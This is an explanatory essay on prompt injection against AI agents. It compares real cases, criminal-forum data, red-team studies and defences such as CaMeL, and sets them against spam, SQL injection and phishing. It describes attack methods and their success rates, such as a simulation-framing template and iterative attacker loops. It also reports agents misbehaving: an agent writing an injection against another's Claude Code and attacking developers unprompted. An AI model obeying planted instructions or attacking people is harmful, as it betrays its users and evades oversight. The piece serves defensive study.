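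Other forum data also show growing interest. The security company Bitsight followed 16 criminal forums from February to August 2026, and Help Net Security reports that mentions of AI agents, indirect injection and the Model Context Protocol (a standard way of connecting agents to tools) rose by 67%. That figure combines the three subjects, so we can't tell how much of the increase was about injection. Some of it may come from criminals who want agents for themselves. One seller offers a hacking agent that runs on stolen access keys for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models, so the keys' owners pay for the computing. Tools like this could make attacks cheaper even if agents became no easier to fool.

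Mentions of phishing on the same forums fell by 8.5% and mentions of ransomware by 49%. Police takedowns and moves to closed channels probably explain part of the fall in ransomware mentions, so these declines don't show that criminals are giving up those crimes.

### Mistaking a lack of attacks for security

Rehberger worries that companies draw the wrong conclusion from a good record. He borrows the term "normalization of deviance" from Diane Vaughan, a sociologist who studied the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger. It describes how an organisation ignores a safety rule, suffers no harm, and gradually comes to treat the new practice as normal. NASA had seen damaged booster seals after earlier shuttle flights, but those flights had landed safely.

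Rehberger, whom Willison quotes, argues that AI companies are doing the same with the output of language models. They know that a model doesn't follow instructions consistently, especially when an attacker is involved, but they let it take actions with serious consequences. Because nothing goes wrong most of the time, they "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security" and relax their checks or remove human oversight altogether.

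How far this applies depends on why attacks have been rare. A year without losses is good evidence that defences work if they have stopped thousands of serious attempts, but almost no evidence if criminals were busy with other things. In the second case, agents have been tested less than the shuttle was, since every launch put the seals under pressure, while an agent that nobody attacks faces no comparable test. A company can get some idea of which case it is in by checking its logs for failed attempts.

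Removing human oversight isn't always careless, however. Anthropic says its automatic classifier would have blocked far more of the dangerous commands than the developers in its study refused, so replacing the human reviewer with the classifier may well have made those sessions safer. Rehberger's criticism applies best to companies that remove a safeguard because nothing has gone wrong yet, without testing what replaces it.

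Willison shares Rehberger's concern, and he forecast that coding agents would cause a disaster of this kind in 2026. By early December that had not clearly happened. The Cline compromise probably came closest, but it did little harm. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, but this happened during a security test, and no outside attacker had taken control of them.

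## What the cases suggest about the contest between attack and defence

Håkon Måløy's Word document still worked on Copilot after 144 days, whereas Anthropic closed Ayush Paul's route out of Claude with one change to a tool. Planted text could fool the models in both products, so the models alone don't explain the difference. The table compares the eight cases on five points that might explain it. In the last column, a defence that limits belief makes the model harder to fool, and one that limits action restricts what a fooled model can do.

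| Case | Who can retry cheaply | Who sees the failures | How a fix reaches users | Does one attack work on many agents? | What the defence limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted web pages | Site owners | Hardly anyone | Separately for each agent | Crude texts seldom worked on any | Belief |
| Paul's site | Paul | Paul, in his server log | To everyone together | No, it relied on Claude's link rules | Action |
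| Cline | Anyone who copied its public settings | The attacker, on the copy | In 30 minutes, after five weeks of warnings | On projects with similar settings | Action |
| Copilot | Anyone with an account | Testers, in their own accounts | To everyone together, but incomplete for Word | Yes, customers share one product | Action (EchoLeak), belief (Word) |
| ChatGPT Atlas | OpenAI | OpenAI, including the agent's reasoning | To everyone together, in a new model | Not reported | Mostly belief |
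| Tests of Claude | Contestants and hired testers | Usually the contestants | With each new model | Often, if it fooled a resistant model first | Belief, plus action in auto mode |
| CaMeL | Attackers, but rewording can't add a step to the plan | The developer, when a policy blocks a call | Separately for each product | Only through steps already in the plan | Action |
| Decoys for hacking agents | Defenders, with many decoys at once | Nobody, if the intruder ignores a decoy | Separately for each network | Several models fell for the same ones | The intruder's belief |

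### What the comparison suggests

Easy retries help an attacker most when the attacker can learn from each failure. *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer* (2026) describes an attack in which the target agent explains why the last attempt failed and a separate model writes the next one. When the researchers removed the target's reasoning from the record it used for that explanation, the attack success rate fell by 6 to 17 percentage points. Wallace and colleagues found that an attacker who keeps revising one text does better than one who spends the same number of tries on unrelated texts.

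Failed attacks can also warn the defender. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C points out that attackers will probably have to refine an attack, so failed tool calls in the logs may reveal it early. But defenders won't see those failures if the attacker practises elsewhere, as Khan did on a copy of Cline's repository.

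Most companies that deploy agents can't study failures as closely as OpenAI can. VentureBeat asked 100 technical decision-makers whether their organisations had bought and installed dedicated tools for filtering prompts and detecting abuse. It reports that 34.7% said yes and the rest said no or weren't sure, though the number who answered this question can't have been exactly 100, since that would give a whole-number percentage.

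Whether an attack works on other models depends partly on which model it first fooled. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, reran 2,679 successful attacks from the Gray Swan contest on 15 models. The 44 attacks that had fooled Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44 to 81% of the time on the other models. None of the attacks that had fooled Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, worked on Opus 4.5. With slight changes, one template that told the agent it was inside a simulation worked in 21 of 41 scenarios and on nine models.

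The software around the model also affects whether an attack works. In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) took 456 attacks that had succeeded in a simple research agent and repeated them on the same models inside Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI. Only 102 (22%) worked again. Some of that drop is probably due to chance, because Dziemian and colleagues found that many attacks failed when rerun on the same model they had first worked on. Still, an attacker evidently gains from knowing the product as well as the model, and Cline had made both public.

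The last column of the table seems the most important. Paul's route and EchoLeak's stayed closed because neither fix depended on the model recognising an attack. Defences that limit what an agent believes need updating as attackers find new wording, but they are easy to add and can be very effective. On a set of tasks where agents were especially vulnerable, Nguyen and colleagues cut the attack success rate from 58.2% to 14.3% by adding a written warning about injections to the agent's instructions. However, the attackers had no chance to adapt to the warning.

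### Three expectations and what would count against them

OpenAI expects defending against prompt injection to be like fighting online scams, in that it can make attacks harder but never stop them entirely. It wants users to be able to trust its agent as they would a competent colleague who knows about security, and plans to train the agent on attacks from real use as well as those OpenAI finds itself. Wallace and colleagues hope for a "flywheel", in which attackers improve by training against tougher defenders, and defenders then improve by training against those attackers.

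Training a model on more attacks doesn't necessarily make it better at resisting new ones. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands* (2026) describes an experiment by researchers in Canada, China and Sweden, who used two automated tools to attack a small model, Qwen3-4B. One tool, PISmith, found 7,132 working attacks, and the other, RL-Hammer, found 4,282. The researchers trained one copy of the model on each collection and tested both copies with new attacks. At worst, the copy trained on the larger collection failed in 19 of 40 tasks, and the other copy failed in 11. The copy trained on the larger collection did worse in three of the four comparisons.

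The researchers suspect that the tools kept rewording a few tricks, so a larger collection contained more versions of the same attacks rather than more kinds of attack. The test was small and used tasks chosen for their weakness. The researchers then rewarded the attacker for finding new techniques and trained the agent to check each action against the user's request. Attackers who revised their texts over about 250 tries broke at most 10% of the same 40 tasks. OpenAI's cycle could therefore work, but the number of attacks it finds is a poor measure of progress.

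OpenAI's view would be less plausible if newly trained attackers broke each new agent as easily as the last, if criminals kept using kinds of attack that OpenAI's search had missed, or if losses grew faster than the use of agents. A model that nobody could fool would show that OpenAI was too pessimistic.

Schneier and Raghavan are more pessimistic. In their 2026 essay *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, published on Schneier on Security, they argue that vendors can block particular attacks but that "general safeguards are impossible with today's LLMs". They compare a language model with a worker at a drive-through restaurant. If a customer asks for the contents of the cash drawer, the worker considers who is asking and what the job involves, and stops when something feels wrong. A model turns all of this into text and tends to answer when a worker would fetch the manager.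 Giving a model tools and independence makes the problem worse because it then acts on its mistakes.

They conclude that an agent can probably have only two of three qualities: fast, smart and secure. They say a restaurant should choose a fast, secure agent that understands only food orders and passes everything else to a manager. They are less certain about the future, writing that nobody knows how much of the weakness is inherent in language models and how much comes from training. They blame training for the models' overconfidence.

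No series of tests can refute the claim that another working attack always exists. The claim about autonomy is easier to check. In *INFUSE*, models that took more steps over ordinary tasks also tended to fall for more attacks (a correlation of about 0.5), but there was no such relationship within a single model. Long tasks alone therefore don't seem to be the cause. If adaptive attackers succeeded less and less over several generations of agents, even as the agents gained tools and lost supervision, that would count against Schneier and Raghavan. Their human benchmark is also less reliable than it looks, since few of the developers in Anthropic's study refused a dangerous command.

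Anthropic's decision to make auto mode the default for many new Claude Code sessions is the clearest sign of what it expects. The decision makes sense if training and automatic checks have made the risk low enough for everyday work, or at least lower than it would be with a tired human reviewer.

In Dziemian and colleagues' contest, Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest attack success rate, at 0.5% of attempts. But contestants succeeded against it at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios, and their successes kept rising roughly in line with their attempts. The 0.5% rate probably overstates the danger from a real attacker's single attempt, because contestants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, advantages that real attackers usually lack.

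Anthropic's view would be less plausible if outsiders spent weeks attacking its current products and succeeded in a large share of the scenarios, or if default sessions caused more damage than sessions with human approval. Johann Rehberger's attack on auto mode is already some evidence against that view, and low scores on stored attacks are only weak evidence for it.

Schneier and Raghavan's claim that another attack always exists and Anthropic's claim that most users will never encounter it could both be true. The disagreement matters most for agents that can take irreversible actions.

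### Spam, SQL injection and phishing

People often compare prompt injection with older problems that defenders eventually brought under some control. The dates for spam and phishing are approximate.

| Problem | First described or recorded | Mass abuse | Effective defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 1978, an advertisement to several hundred users of ARPANET, a forerunner of the internet | From the mid-1990s | Statistical filters, from about 2002 |
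| SQL injection | 1990s | Peak around 2010 | Sending commands and data separately; now rare in websites |
| Phishing | Mid-1990s, thefts of AOL passwords | From about 2003 | Partial: security keys, from about 2014 |
| Prompt injection | 2022 | Unclear | Partial: limits on action, such as CaMeL, from 2025 |

The evidence on whether mass abuse of prompt injection has begun varies by source. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* reports that the security company Ox Security surveyed 542,207 open-source components between July and October 2026. Prompt injection or tool poisoning (hostile instructions in a tool that an agent uses) appeared in 26% of the agent skills it flagged as suspicious and 22% of the flagged MCP servers, which connect agents to tools. These percentages cover only the flagged components, and they measure attempts rather than losses.

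Spam filters benefit from the spammer's need for volume. A mail provider sees the same message arrive in thousands of mailboxes, and blocking most copies can wipe out the spammer's thin profit. Blocking could also make planted pages aimed at any agent that visits unprofitable, according to the profit model for such pages. But an email aimed at one agent with access to a wallet has to get through only once. A missed attack also does more harm than a missed advertisement, which a user can delete in a second.

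David C calls it dangerous to compare prompt injection with SQL injection, because a language model has no built-in separation between commands and data that developers could enforce. He suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a program that someone without authority can manipulate into misusing its own authority.

He therefore expects companies to reduce the damage rather than fix the weakness. He recommends a rule from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model reading somebody's text should have no more privileges than that person. Under this rule, an assistant would lose access to sensitive tools while it read a stranger's email. He also warns buyers to distrust any product that claims to stop prompt injection.

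Developers could have prevented SQL injection for years before most of them did, and David C fears a similar wave of breaches as companies build language models into most of their applications. Defenders do have an advantage this time. Although Microsoft and OpenAI have no complete fix for prompt injection, they can change an agent for every customer at once, whereas each website's developers had to repair their own code.

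Phishing is the closest match, because it also works through a plausible story that no filter reliably catches. The best technical defence against it limits what a deceived person can do. A security key responds only to the genuine website, so someone fooled by a fake login page still gives the thief nothing that works. Google said in 2018 that none of its more than 85,000 employees had lost a work account to phishing since early 2017, when it made such keys compulsory.

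Every copy of a model has the same weaknesses, so an attacker can practise on one in private and then use the finished text against all the model's users. A thief can't rehearse on a copy of a human victim, and people differ from one another. One update can also protect all the model's users, while each person has to learn about a new scam separately.

### Do more capable models favour attackers or defenders?

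A more capable model may be better at noticing a trick, but also better at carrying out the attacker's instructions. Comparisons within model families point both ways. (The numbers with a B give a model's size in billions of parameters.)

| Family | Test | Less capable model | More capable model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 | Dziemian and colleagues | Haiku: 1.3% | Opus: 0.5% |
| Gemma 3 | Nguyen and colleagues | 12B: 18.7% | 27B: 13.8% |
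| Llama 3 | Nguyen and colleagues | 3B: 29.9% | 8B: 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5 | Nguyen and colleagues | 14B: 20.9% | 32B: 25.7% |
| GPT-5 | Nguyen and colleagues | Nano: 8.4% | GPT-5: 26.3% |

GPT-5 often treated planted instructions as a necessary step in the user's task and carried them out. It still completed the user's task in 94.3% of the attacked runs, so many users would have noticed nothing wrong. Attacks on the later GPT-5.4 succeeded 12.6% of the time, half as often as on GPT-5 but still more often than on the small Nano.

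Across all their models, Nguyen and colleagues found only a weak link between general ability and resistance (a correlation of −0.28 between scores on a knowledge test and attack success). Dziemian and colleagues found −0.31 across 13 models, which could easily be chance. In *Meta-SecAlign* (2025), the most capable of three undefended Llama models was the easiest to fool. *RIPA* (2026), a small study of robots controlled by language models, also found a large Llama model more vulnerable than two small ones. Training seems to matter more than general ability. In *Meta-SecAlign*, training against injections lowered the attack success rate for all three models.

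More time to reason usually helps the defender. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025) found that OpenAI's reasoning models resisted attacks better when they reasoned for longer, but that an attacker could sometimes trick the smaller o1-mini into reasoning less. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (2025) found that longer reasoning also helped small open models resist prompt injection. When attackers could read the reasoning, however, longer reasoning made the models easier to attack, so a company that shows users its agent's reasoning may lose part of the benefit.

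When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on Kimi K2, the attacks worked 30% of the time with reasoning switched on and 35% with it off. The real benefit of reasoning may be larger, because the collection included attacks that contestants had developed against the reasoning version.

Attackers improve as well. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) paired attacking and target models in more than 600 combinations. An attacker's average success rose almost linearly with its score on a general knowledge test. Success against a given target fell sharply once the target's score passed the attacker's. Four early Llama models resisted more than their scores predicted, probably because of heavy safety training.

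Panfilov and colleagues forecast that human attackers will become less effective as models improve, while better open models will endanger systems already in use. However, they tested jailbreaks, which a target can resist by recognising that a request is harmful. This is less useful against an injection that asks for a harmless-looking payment or package.

The forecast does fit Google DeepMind's tests, in which Gemini 4 Argon was both the hardest Gemini model to break and the best at breaking the others. Progress therefore seems to favour whoever has the better model at the time. Companies that run the newest models may gain on attackers, but an agent left on a two-year-old model becomes easier to attack as attackers' models improve. Strong attackers may also become cheaper. *Agent Against Agent* (2026) presents PIMiner, an attacking agent meant to narrow the gap between cheaper search methods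 and trained attackers such as GPT-Red.

### How far this is a preview of conflict between AI systems

Some features of these cases would probably appear in any conflict between AI systems. Each side changes its methods when the other does. Attempts and decoys take so little effort that an attacker can fail most of the time and a defender can set a hundred decoys. Agents already work on both sides. GPT-Red trained against its own opponents, Tracebit's decoys delayed hacking agents, and a Mythos 5 agent wrote an injection targeting someone else's Claude Code.

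But in a prompt injection, an outsider supplies the hostile aim. The hotel agent has no use for the traveller's booking confirmation, and without the hidden paragraph it would have compared three hotels. Defences therefore try to keep the agent working for its user. CaMeL, for example, keeps untrusted text from changing the privileged model's plan, but it trusts the model itself. If that model had a harmful aim of its own, CaMeL would carry out the harmful plan wherever its policies allowed.

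The defender also has unusual control over the target. OpenAI can inspect, retrain or switch off its own agent, but two hostile organisations couldn't do that to each other's agents.

Most injections also stop working when the session ends. False memories are an exception, but David Kasabji of the security company Conscia says in IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* that researchers still demonstrate them far more often than attackers use them. He expects attackers to adopt them as a quiet way to keep influence over an assistant.

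A low rate of successful injections is a poor guide to what an agent will do on its own. Mythos 5 was the second hardest model to hijack in Anthropic's July 2026 table, but that same month it attacked real software developers in AISI's test without having been hijacked.
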